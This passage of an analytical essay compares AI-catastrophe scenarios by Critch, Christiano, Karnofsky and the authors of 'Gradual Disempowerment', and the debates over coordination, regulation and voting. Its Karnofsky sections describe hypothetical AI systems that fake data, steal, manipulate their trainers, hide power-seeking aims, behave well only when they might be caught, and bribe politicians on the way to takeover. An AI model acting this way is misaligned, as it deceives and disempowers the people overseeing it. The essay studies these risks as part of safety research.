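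Rohin Shah suggested in his newsletter summary that the story depends on both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that it would stop being plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. He and Christiano still disagreed about where an additional researcher would do more good. Critch wanted more people working on how companies and countries could bargain with one another, while Christiano thought alignment research was the easiest way to make progress.

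### What it costs to keep human values

Critch believes companies and cultures that care only about acquiring resources tend to beat those that also care about, say, people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. Someone who cares about human flourishing can also invest, and needs to spend only a little along the way.

Christiano said that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. He added that taxes typically move more than that from high savers to low savers. The loss may be smaller than he estimated. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, yours will have grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and your share will have fallen by less than a third.

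The result is much worse for people who save at today's rates. Christiano said the world saves only about 25% of its income, while power-seeking companies might save close to 100%. On the same formula, a person who saves 25% while the others save everything would be ten times richer after the 10,000-fold growth but have a thousandth of their original share. That person could live very well but have almost no say in anything. It would then matter whether the others respected property rights, and Christiano thought insecure property and war were the most obvious ways this kind of competition could cause harm.

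Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run. He was worried about the early period, when several groups are racing. He imagined two cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. A subculture that prefers efficiency develops within A, so subtly that the leaders of A and B don't meet to regulate it. The subculture makes A more productive and threatening, and by then A's leaders have little power to suppress it. To keep up, B allows a similar subculture to grow. These small advantages accumulate, and neither culture ends up with what it wanted.

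Christiano kept asking why the efficient subculture would win if the people who cared about human values were also free to invest. Critch answered that these people would often find it easiest to gain influence by copying or funding the efficient subculture. He added that the production-focused parts of A and B might cooperate better than A and B do, because a simple goal is easier to agree on. Christiano couldn't see why, arguing that an American widget maker that shared its know-how freely with Chinese widget makers would lose out to American firms that sold theirs. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it, then said he planned to write up the main confusions in a new post. He had described the advantage several times by then, but hadn't given the concrete example Christiano was asking for.

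If Christiano is right that keeping its check-ins would make a company grow only a little more slowly than its rivals, one company could probably refuse and remain large for a long time. But it couldn't keep the air breathable by itself, because its rivals would be using the same air. An agreement among the companies would be easier to reach if each had to give up only a little.

### Who could have changed the ending

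A board that waives its check-ins comes closer to facing a juncture than anyone who repairs a faulty measure in Christiano's first story, because it is an identifiable body that can say no. In Critch's version, the company's chief executive may even have warned the board that decisions would fit its wishes less well, though not that everyone might die. But the board's refusal would bind only its own company. The other companies would keep speeding up, at least until they had a reason to follow its example.

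Governments have more power than boards do, and Carl Shulman argued in the comments that Critch had underestimated them. He noted that the United States then had an economy of more than $20 trillion, or more than $40 trillion with its NATO allies and Japan. China's was more than $14 trillion, and the world's was more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, accept large losses and still be ahead of any small country with looser rules. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about the danger, the leaders would know that their own lives were at risk. Shulman thought this would motivate them as the threat of nuclear war does, and much more strongly than the altruism needed to deal with climate change.

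This is a good answer to version 1c if the strict countries are large, but it is less convincing if the large countries are racing each other. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the risks. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity went extinct, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single actor. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

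Lawmakers could make a less dramatic choice much earlier by changing the legal test for harm. They could require courts to consider whether people can still audit a company or do without it, as well as whether its prices are low. No board would then have to give up an advantage on its own. But lawmakers would have to act while the companies were still making almost everyone better off, and companies could move to a country that kept the old test. The change would work best in a market too big for them to abandon.

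The choice Critch cares about most is a bargain among the competitors, which he calls "the win scenario". He thinks it can be easier to persuade a whole group than one of its members. If your friend's group is heading to a restaurant you want her to avoid, you can try to persuade her to leave, but she would lose everyone else's company. It may be simpler to suggest another restaurant to the whole group, since their agreement on the first was probably fragile and she will go where they go. Similarly, a board that can't keep its check-ins while its rivals drop theirs might be happy to keep them if everyone does.

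Once the walkers have chosen a new restaurant, none of them gains by going to the old one alone, whereas a company that has agreed with the others to slow down could gain by secretly speeding up. Formal models of races make this incentive precise. A suggestion therefore won't be enough, and the companies would need some way to check on one another and punish cheating. They might also need legal permission, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals, an obstacle Critch mentions.

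Critch says he considers these problems tractable, but he deliberately leaves the solutions for later. He mentions research that found historical precedents for races to the top as well as to the bottom, and notes that some robust agent-agnostic processes are good for people. For example, he endorses a proposal in which companies would compete to supply regulation for AI. If that worked, competitive pressure would help maintain the checks.

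Any such bargain would have to come fairly early in the story. While boards still hold regular check-ins, outsiders can ask them for records and notice when the check-ins stop. Once the companies have moved their business into transactions no human can follow, a board would struggle to prove that its own company was keeping the agreement, let alone find out whether the others were.

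## Karnofsky's stumbling scenario and its repeated debate

People argue constantly about automation in Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (January 2023), whereas companies in Critch's story automate without much argument. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, where his wife is president. He calls the scenario his basic default picture of what happens if people pay little attention to the risks beforehand, though he thinks the details are very unlikely to come true. In *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives soon and on something like the current course.

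### From rude chatbots to defeat

The scenario starts with customer service. AI systems give customers false information, tell them how to do illegal things, or insult them. Companies penalise these answers in training, which can make the systems refuse to answer reasonable questions, so companies train against that too. The problems become much rarer. Some people conclude that the market ensures safety, because nobody can sell a product that misbehaves.

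Later, AI systems are about as useful to a research team as a top human scientist. They write papers on better algorithms almost by themselves and design better chips. They are also very helpful in safety research, but that field gets far less money and attention. Companies start giving the systems open-ended instructions, such as "design a car that outsells the current ones", and reinforce whatever looks successful to human judges.

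The new faults are more worrying. AI systems fake data to make an algorithm look good, steal from bank accounts when told to make money, and manipulate their trainers emotionally to get better ratings. Developers respond as they did to the rude chatbots, by recreating the situation and training against the behaviour, and incidents become rarer again. But in the scenario, as in the worse case from Christiano's talk, the systems have learned to steal only when they can get away with it. That gives them a reason to plan very far ahead, and perhaps to remove humans' power to penalise anything.

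Karnofsky names this difficulty after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding a sophisticated doping operation. If incidents drop after training, the system may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. A system that behaves well whenever it might get caught would still be useful if auditors checked it in enough places, but nobody would know how it would behave once humans had lost power over it.

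Developers have other options at this stage, such as having ordinary software run each new algorithm and record the results, so that no AI system reports its own figures. This takes extra work, and people would be tempted to drop it once the systems seemed reliable.

AI systems are then deployed on a mass scale. They manage companies' finances, run drone fleets and help politicians draft laws, and many of them are built by other AI systems. The warning signs also get stronger. Researchers who examine the systems' inner workings often find hints that a system is seeking as much power as it can get without being detected. One AI system robs a bank after other AI systems switch off the bank's security. A political party that supports AI rights takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AI systems bribed or manipulated the party's members. In the end AI systems run everything, and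 humans either live under their control or die out, perhaps because they were a nuisance.

### What B proposes and why A refuses

After the second round of fixes and before mass deployment, Karnofsky's scenario includes a dialogue between two people at a leading AI company. A wants to go on, and B objects. A seems to be in charge, since A pitches to investors and decides on budgets.

A is pleased because the company should soon be able to build a model ten times as big as the state of the art. B worries that licensing it to military and financial customers could lead to disaster. A replies that the disaster to prevent is a competitor getting to market first. B explains that the worry is AI defeating all of humanity, and A answers that safety training has been incredibly successful. A has a chart showing that incidents become rarer as systems become more powerful, and extends the trend to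 a model that should essentially never have one.

B replies that cleverer systems may just be harder to catch. Specialists had spent about a week on one AI system that stole money and still couldn't explain why. A asks for evidence that the systems are hiding anything. B thinks the company should have to provide evidence that they aren't, and starts making proposals.

| B's proposal | A's reply | Ground for refusing |
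|---|---|---|
| Show that the risk is low before going on | Nobody knows how, and every method is speculative | No reliable method |
| Stop until someone can show it | A less cautious company will go ahead | Competitors |
| Lobby the government to regulate every company | The concern is theoretical, and other countries would catch up | Doubt about the danger, and competitors |
| Buy some time | The company would lose its place at the cutting edge | Competitors |
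| Tighten security against foreign spies | Security is already intense, and more would cost too much time | Competitors |
| Give safety research a larger share of staff and money | The company can't spare them | Competitors |

A expresses doubt about the danger mostly at the beginning, before B has proposed anything. After that, A mainly points to competitors, and someone who agreed with B about the danger could give most of the same replies. But even without competitors, A could still point to the chart. B therefore has to convince A of the danger and also find a precaution that lets the company keep its position.

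A's answer hardly changes as B's requests get smaller, but the competitive argument is weaker against some requests than others. It is strong against stopping unilaterally. It is an odd objection to better security, because A claims to worry about other countries catching up, and a spy who stole the code would help them do that. It is also weak against a slightly larger research budget, since A has just announced more progress than expected.

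A does have a point about proof. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low, but can't convince others that it is high either. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a strong enough case that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed.

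### What it would take for B to win

After the dialogue, Karnofsky writes that "many versions of the above debate happen", at successive stages of development and in many different places, and that most people carry on regardless. This passage is central to the scenario because it explains how everyone can hear the warning, and many can have the power to act on it, without anyone deciding the outcome.

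The debate takes place in many companies, so a win for B in one doesn't stop the others. It also recurs at different stages, so a win might not last. If A agrees not to train the bigger model, someone can propose it again next month, whereas a model that the company has trained and licensed to its customers is hard to take back. Even if B would probably win any single debate, B could easily lose one in a long series, and one loss might be enough.

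A single debate meets most of the criteria for a juncture. A could say yes, and the company could carry out several of B's proposals, even if stopping completely would be very expensive. A knows roughly what is at stake, because B has explained it and A has told investors that this could be the most powerful technology in history. But if everyone else still acted as they did, the other companies would keep building and deploying their systems, so A's agreement to stop probably wouldn't change the outcome.

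Karnofsky has since applied this reasoning to real companies in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He said that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting ambitious people. He expected that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, which is a reason for some caution about a conclusion that favours the company continuing its work.

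He also rejects the common view that all the companies want to slow down and race only because of one another. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the danger, or perhaps don't mind it. If he is right, A's refusal to lobby for regulation does more damage than its refusal to stop, because companies that want to race would need rules to slow them down, while reluctant ones might agree to do so voluntarily. In the same interview he said he saw no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy.

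### Why the late calls for a halt fail

Once the warning signs are strong, many people around the world call for an immediate halt to AI development. Others answer that the incidents are anomalies, or that their country has to stay ahead. Karnofsky adds that "it's just too late" anyway. By the time people have noticed and diagnosed one incident, developers have greatly improved the AI system behind it, and AI has gained more influence over the economy.

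This explains why people can't keep up by investigating one incident at a time. It doesn't quite show that a general halt is impossible, since people could stop development without first diagnosing every incident. A better reason would be that AI systems already run finances, factories and drones, and a halt to development would leave those systems in place. Karnofsky doesn't say when governments lose the ability to switch them off, so it's unclear whether the people who resist a halt prevent it or are arguing about something that is no longer possible.

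The four questions therefore have different answers here than in A's office. People have much better evidence of the danger. But although many people ask for a halt, nobody clearly has the power to order one. The alternative may no longer be available, and one government or company acting alone would probably change very little. Karnofsky also warns that progress could be so fast that people get fewer warnings than in this scenario.

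### The opponent behind the debate

In Critch's production web, the danger comes from what the companies do openly, and everyone eventually sees it. Karnofsky's systems conceal aims that conflict with human interests. By an aim he means a state of the world that a system's choices and plans work towards, as a chess program works towards checkmate. The opponent in his scenario is roughly the same as in *AI 2027*, but there is no committee that votes on it. His scenario is closest to the second part of Christiano's story, where systems also behave well in order to gain influence.

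The incidents on A's chart become rarer partly because the AI systems avoid detection, so A's case looks stronger the better they hide. When researchers later find signs of power-seeking, other researchers publish work that supposedly shows the systems are safe. Some of these researchers dislike alarmists or do careless work, but AI systems may have bribed or manipulated others, which would mean that humans are no longer the only ones shaping the debate.

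In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky describes an even harder case. He says that in many ways the best strategy for an AI system that wants power is to do nothing suspicious and be as helpful and honest as possible while people make it more capable and put it in charge of more things. B would then have no thefts or faked data to point to, only perhaps some ambiguous signs from inside the system.

The systems' aims are hidden, so researchers might settle the disagreement about the chart if they could reliably show what a system was working towards. A similar discovery wouldn't help much in Critch's story, where the main difficulty is getting the companies to stop.

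Karnofsky admits that his argument for hidden aims is far from conclusive, and he also considers what might happen if training works as intended. An authoritarian government could steal a leading system and use it to defeat its enemies. Companies could sell AI to anyone, and people might use it to flood the world with propaganda or develop weapons that nobody can defend against. The least cautious people would still have an outsized effect. A and B would therefore still have much to argue about if every system did what its owner wanted.

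### How B could make better offers

Karnofsky ends the post with four ways to do better. The first is stronger alignment research, done in advance. He imagines methods for reading a system's aims, systems with deliberately limited knowledge or goals, and AI systems that check one another. B could then suggest some cheap additions to the training procedure and a few extra tests, instead of asking A to wait for a speculative field to make progress. A might still doubt the danger, but would have much less reason to refuse.

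Standards and monitoring would deal with the competitors. Karnofsky compares them to the Clean Air Act and fuel economy rules. A company might not voluntarily delay its products to reduce pollution, but once the law requires it to reduce pollution, doing so becomes part of making a profit. Leading AI companies could begin by committing not to build or deploy systems that they can't convincingly show to be safe. Investors and potential employees would press newer companies to do the same. Governments could later turn the commitments into laws and treaties, and could also look for secret projects and try to stop them, by means ranging from sanctions to military attacks.

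B could then tell A that the company's rivals have to pass the same tests. Karnofsky also suggests agreeing in advance that certain evidence isn't good enough, and a chart of falling incident numbers would be an obvious example. Such commitments may not last. Karnofsky led the 2026 revision that removed Anthropic's implied promise to pause on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down and others didn't, which is also A's argument.

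Another remedy is a company that is both successful and careful. Karnofsky thinks one company months ahead of its competitors could enormously improve the situation. It could put its money, best people and AI systems into safety research and publish the results. It could also warn the world about danger signs in its own systems, and buy other companies or offer them a share of its profits in return for some control over what they deploy. A's company may be in this position, since it is about to build a model ten times as big as any other. B could then propose using the lead to make everyone safer, which might change the outcome even where stopping wouldn't. But Karnofsky acknowledges that a company doing all this might find it very hard to stay in the lead.

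The last remedy is strong security. If nobody could steal a careful company's systems, the company could take precautions without someone less careful getting its work. B already asks for this in the dialogue, but A may not be able to provide it alone. According to a RAND paper that Karnofsky cites in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the highest level of protection for AI models is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. B may therefore have to take this proposal to the government too.

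Karnofsky doesn't think people need to get all of this right. In *Success without dignity*, a companion piece, he calls the stumbling scenario his "failure story" and says his success stories depend on a leading AI company and a standards organisation making many good choices. But he gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Human-level AI might be fairly easy to align, and people could then use it to work on harder problems. He argues that every bit of alignment research, monitoring and security improves the odds. On that view, B's smallest request, for a few more safety researchers, would have been worth granting even though it probably wouldn't have decided the outcome.

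## Gradual disempowerment and the objection that people would notice and vote

In Karnofsky's dialogue, B worries about AI systems that hide their aims. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their economies, cultures and states even if AI systems do what their designers intend. They released the paper in January 2025 and presented a version of it, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

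Many readers objected that people would notice what was happening and vote to stop it, or at least ask their AI systems what to do. Several of the paper's authors answered them online, often at length.

### Why institutions serve people

People keep institutions serving their interests partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues think people also depend on implicit alignment, meaning that economies, states and cultures tend to serve human interests because they need human work and cooperation. This need protects the public, though nobody designed it to. For example, an employer needs workers who are healthy enough to work, and a government that wants to fire on a crowd needs people willing to do it.

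The constraints weaken once AI can do the work better or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reach that point in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. They expect managers and officials to feel pressure to involve fewer people, and those who resist to eventually be replaced by those who don't. This is the competitive pressure Critch describes, extended from companies to whole societies.

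People can still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices have less influence. A person without a wage can still choose between two brands of shoes but has little money to spend, so manufacturers will cater more to customers with money.

Culture has depended on people too. A custom that left people unable to feed themselves would usually die out with them. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt such a custom and keep growing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson is otherwise critical of the paper but thinks this is a great point.

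### From taxes to representation

Most modern governments get their revenue largely from taxes on their citizens' wages and on what they buy with those wages. They therefore want people who are healthy, educated and willing to work. Because citizens can withhold something the government needs, they are in a good position to demand a say in how it governs.

Suppose companies replace most workers with AI, and the government taxes the companies' profits instead. Its revenue may well rise, but the share that comes from workers falls, say from four-fifths to a tenth. A general strike that could once have bankrupted the government is now a nuisance. Teaching people useful skills no longer brings in much tax, so schools become an expense like any other. The government still holds elections, but it loses less by disappointing voters.

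The same government may have much better tools for influencing what people think. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to make it harder for citizens to organise, just when they have less to bargain with.

The paper supports this argument with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and often give their citizens little say. The comparison is helpful but doesn't show the outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. Today's democracies would also start with elections, courts and parties in place. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need people at all.

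A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, but suggested that people can rely on this only while they remain economically indispensable.

### Shifted burdens

If the economy stops paying people, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. That would solve the immediate problem, but people would depend on the state for things they used to earn. They would need good control over the state when it had the least reason to listen to them.

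Citizens might use culture to hold the state accountable, through journalism, political parties and a strong belief that governments owe people a living. But AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence both politicians and public opinion. Using one institution to correct another shifts the burden onto the institution doing the correcting, which is under similar pressure itself.

Davidson suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, and politicians wouldn't have to redistribute money every year.

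Kulveit replied to Davidson that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson answered that this is already true. But another reply, written on Kulveit's behalf, argued that the dependence would become more serious, because someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might.

Davidson's scheme would still be an improvement, since a government would probably find it harder to seize everyone's shares than to cut a benefit. It would also create something close to a juncture, because a legislature could give people a lasting source of influence by setting up the scheme while they still had some leverage. If it waited, nobody might be able to force it to act.

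### What the paper proposes

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and politics. They discuss limits on AI, such as laws that require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict what AI systems can own. Taxes on income from AI could support people and help them keep taking part.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes giving people more influence, for instance through faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that speak for individuals. It calls for research into how a whole civilisation, rather than a single AI system, could stay aligned with human interests.

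"Gradual Disempowerment" admits that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The limits on AI it discusses would put whoever adopts them at a disadvantage, as slowing down would for a single country in Christiano's story. Measuring the process costs little and puts nobody at a disadvantage, but somebody still has to act on the results.

### Choices that count for less

For much of this account, it is easy to say who could choose and what else they could do. Voters can elect someone else, shareholders can replace a board, and consumers can refuse a product. People may find it harder to tell what is at stake, because output is growing and each new use of AI looks like an improvement.

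These choices also have less effect over time. An early election might decide whether a country taxes AI profits or lets AI systems own companies. Twenty years later, an election under the same rules might only decide who signs what the AI systems have drafted. No single election has to be the last one that matters, so voters can't know which one to treat as their final chance.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative account is similarly slow, but it gives people more to react to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms that lead to collapse in Kasirzadeh's main scenario as manipulation, security threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights.

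In Kulveit's account, institutions could become richer and more efficient while they stop serving people. Measures that help society withstand shocks would be useful against the danger Kasirzadeh describes, but they might do little against Kulveit's, where a very stable state could be part of the problem.

### Whether honest advisers would be enough

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, thought the danger would not be existential if each AI system faithfully served its user. People would ask their AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and they would reject any that would make them lose all their power.

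This argument works even if people are self-interested. Shareholders, directors and officials would want to know whether they were about to lose their own positions, and the commenter found it hard to believe that none of them would ask. If a few organisations went astray anyway, the rest of society could use the courts against them, and in almost all cases people could vote to change course. The commenter still worried that some people would use AI to seize power from others, and granted that problems requiring coordination might be harder.

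One of the paper's authors replied that, even now, leaders have less power than this objection implies. Prime ministers and chief executives get money and status from their institutions, and in return mostly do what those institutions need. An AI system inside a government might serve it in the same way. The system might warn a citizen that the state needs massive reform, then explain that its overseers don't allow it to help.

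People might also ignore good advice. In the replies to Davidson, one of the authors points to a list by Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, of examples of what Byrnes calls the "conservation of wisdom". In one example, Hugo Chávez could have asked the best economists in the world about price controls, and they would have told him that the controls would be bad for Venezuela. Byrnes also mentions the American officials who restricted COVID testing early in the pandemic. He thinks such officials ask what the standard procedure is, or which decision is least likely to embarrass them, so they might never ask an honest adviser the question that matters.

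These cases show that access to advice isn't enough. They are less convincing when the advice concerns the leader's own survival, which is the case the commenter had in mind. A president who cares little about bad economic policy will probably still care about losing the presidency to an AI.

Leaders could also understand the danger and still be unable to avoid it. A defender of the paper described two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, while B adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive but its humans would no longer be in charge.

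The commenter asked why only one team should survive. They argued, much as Christiano had in reply to Critch, that if B's AI really serves B's humans, it can seek power just as A's does, and keeping those humans in charge puts B at very little disadvantage. The disadvantage becomes large only if B has to slow down to make its AI trustworthy.

In the commenter's example, only one team can win, and B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. B spends a month on safety research, which has a 50% chance of working. To win, B must now start more than a month ahead, which has a 2/6 chance. Its chance of winning with a trustworthy AI is therefore 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6. If it hadn't needed the month, its chance would have been about 1/2.

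The commenter sees this as a serious loss, but one that happens only once and is caused by misaligned AI. The result would be much worse if B had to repeat the month's work for every new generation of AI. If it faced the same odds independently each time, it would have only a 1 in 216 chance of getting through three generations. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether safety work can be done once or must continue permanently.

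A national vote could impose the same month's work on every company in the country, but rivals abroad would need an agreement between governments.

Better AI might make such agreements easier. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a response to the paper, includes the claim that current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient. A reader objected that corrigible AI would solve exactly this problem. The reader meant AI that works as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg, rather than as an independent agent.

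One of the paper's authors doubted that even fully aligned AI representatives could always solve collective problems, but he wasn't certain. He asked whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. For example, several small states in an arms race could each have an excellent AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race, or they might try to outdo one another with threats they couldn't take back. The weaker states might also refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless.

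### Whether the problems can wait

Davidson asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. With an AI takeover or a coup, it may be too late to respond by the time people see the danger, and a powerful opponent will be working against them. Gradual disempowerment gives them longer to learn. They could also use powerful AI to help, and they would have stronger reasons to act as their losses grew. He concludes that most work on the problem can wait.

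This is a good argument if people keep their ability to respond while they learn. But the workers who lose their wages first will have strong reasons to object and less and less to bargain with. The owners of AI companies will have plenty of power, and they may be very happy with how things are going.

Davidson agrees that most people could lose out in this way, but he doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between them may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. Competition also doesn't force anyone to let AI own things, since a person can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, leave it unsupervised, and still keep the money.

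Someone defending Kulveit pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Others replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they would favour the humans who are allowed to invest. This supports Davidson's view that extreme inequality among humans is the more likely result.

Davidson made a similar argument about politics. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and if alignment works, they can get truthful advice. He couldn't see why they would compete so hard that they all lost power. He guessed that scenarios where alignment is solved but every human still loses power are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

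One of the paper's authors could easily imagine such an outcome. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system take over and do as it pleased. If enough leaders took this deal, the others might have to take it too to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do it.

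Davidson then tried to make the best case for the paper himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds more adapting their products. In his scenario, people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Companies gradually stop selling systems that are truthful on some subjects, because truthful answers make the companies look bad. The companies come to believe their own products' answers, so even the people in charge no longer get good advice.

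A minority who still want the truth can't persuade the rest, who hear every warning as an attack. If society votes on what to do with its resources, the minority loses. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still didn't consider it a very large threat. The scenario is also a direct problem for the voting objection, because the voters choose badly even though the election is fair and everyone takes part.

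### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. He thinks it might be a grave mistake not to hand over control, and compares leaving decisions to humans in a world with such AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

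Kulveit replied that it depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If the American government's AI systems serve the government as an institution, officials may approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship, which many officials and citizens would resist. "Aligned AI" could mean either arrangement, so somebody has to choose between them or find a better one.

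Commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper (2025), Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might even be good from an impartial ethical perspective. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and that people generally don't regret this.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, uses the same history as a warning. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said that English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could "see what's happening", but mostly didn't share in the new wealth. He added that kings went from having absolute power to being figureheads with very little freedom to act.

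The aristocrats are a better example for Duvenaud's purposes than the kings. As a commenter on Davidson's post objected, British kings resisted losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and opponents later overthrew James II. After the American and French revolutions, Parliament could ask for power instead of fighting for it. On this reading, a few violent defeats persuaded later monarchs to give up power peacefully, which is closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to Kulveit's story.

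The aristocrats' decline shows that a rich and well-informed group can lose its position without choosing to. It is weaker evidence that a whole species would, because the people who gained from the decline were also human, and most of them had good reason to welcome it.

### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these accounts resist too little. He writes that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include feedback that makes the danger grow but none that slows it down, and that society in their accounts slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He thinks this treats technology as if it developed by its own logic and people merely adapted to it.

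He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People choose once when they invent something and again when they decide whether to use it.

Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, people might react to AI before it has taken their jobs. He calls the resulting break in social life a "social singularity" and says the expectation of very advanced AI could cause one before the technology arrives.

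The timing of public fear about AI matters for the voting objection because early resistance would be much more effective. If fear grows faster than AI's capabilities, people might organise while they still have some leverage.

The criticism isn't entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do consider that people might use the state and culture to protect their economic position, and they explain why companies would work against this. In their account, people put up some opposition but lose. Jedlička is right that they say little about how the struggle would go, and they don't make clear why companies should usually win it.

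Conflict would not necessarily make people safer, either. Jedlička's list of social processes includes countermobilisation, emotional attachment and lock-in. Some people may become attached to AI systems and campaign on their behalf. He expects the future to branch, reverse or change abruptly, without claiming that it will turn out well. But a strike ballot or a parliamentary fight over automation would at least give identifiable people a specific decision to make.

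### What people could check

Some of these disagreements are about values or definitions. Evidence can't settle whether humans should want to remain in charge if an AI would govern better. Davidson says power will concentrate among a few humans, so he accepts much of what Kulveit expects to happen to everyone else. The commenter who trusted AI advisers also said the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

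Other disagreements are about facts. When a ministry adopts an AI system, investigators could find out who can change its instructions. Kulveit expects such systems to serve the institution, while Davidson expects the people in office to notice and adjust them. Researchers could also check whether companies still sell AI systems that give unwelcome answers and whether anybody uses them, and run experiments to test whether more capable AI negotiators reach agreement more often.

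Another commenter on the paper said complete disempowerment would be less likely if developers can prevent AI systems from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements, if no powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it is confident they are aligned, and if there is no war that could destroy humanity. The commenter wasn't very sure about the first condition. They put the chance of scheming by AI systems that can replace humans at perhaps 20%, and the chance of egregious lying or tampering without scheming at perhaps 10%.

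The commenter agreed with Kulveit that if people lost one of these conditions, the feedback loops described in the paper would make recovery difficult. Changes in property law and the outbreak of a war would be easy to notice, but lying by AI systems might not be.

Researchers could also test how tax revenue affects representation, though it would take time. If some governments come to depend on AI profits sooner than others, researchers could compare how these governments treat their citizens, and check whether citizens stay better represented in countries with strong democratic institutions.

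Figures on how many people use AI don't show much about disempowerment on their own. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who writes all their code with AI hasn't necessarily lost any important kind of power. The post suggests combining usage figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. An interviewer could ask the programmer whether they still understand the code, and whether they could reject the AI's suggestions and keep their job.

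## When one actor's refusal changes the outcome in models of competition

In all four accounts, states, companies or managers that hold back lose their place to others that don't. This happens only if holding back is a serious disadvantage, rivals carry on when they see someone stop, and a smaller or later competitor loses most of its influence. These conditions are assumed in the stories, but in models of competition they are numbers that can be varied, sometimes with a different outcome.

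### The cost of holding back

Suppose a firm keeps human checks on its decisions and grows 27% a year, while its rivals drop theirs and grow 30%. After ten years, the firm has grown almost elevenfold, but the ratio of its size to theirs has fallen to (1.27/1.30)^10, or about 79% of its starting value. At that rate, the ratio takes about 30 years to halve. If the checks cut the firm's growth to 10% a year, the ratio falls to about 19% of its starting value after ten years and halves in a little over four years.

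At 27%, the firm is somewhat behind but can still bid for large contracts and show customers that careful work is possible, while at 10% it soon hardly matters to anyone else. "Falls behind" describes both cases, and the stories leave out how much the checks slow growth.

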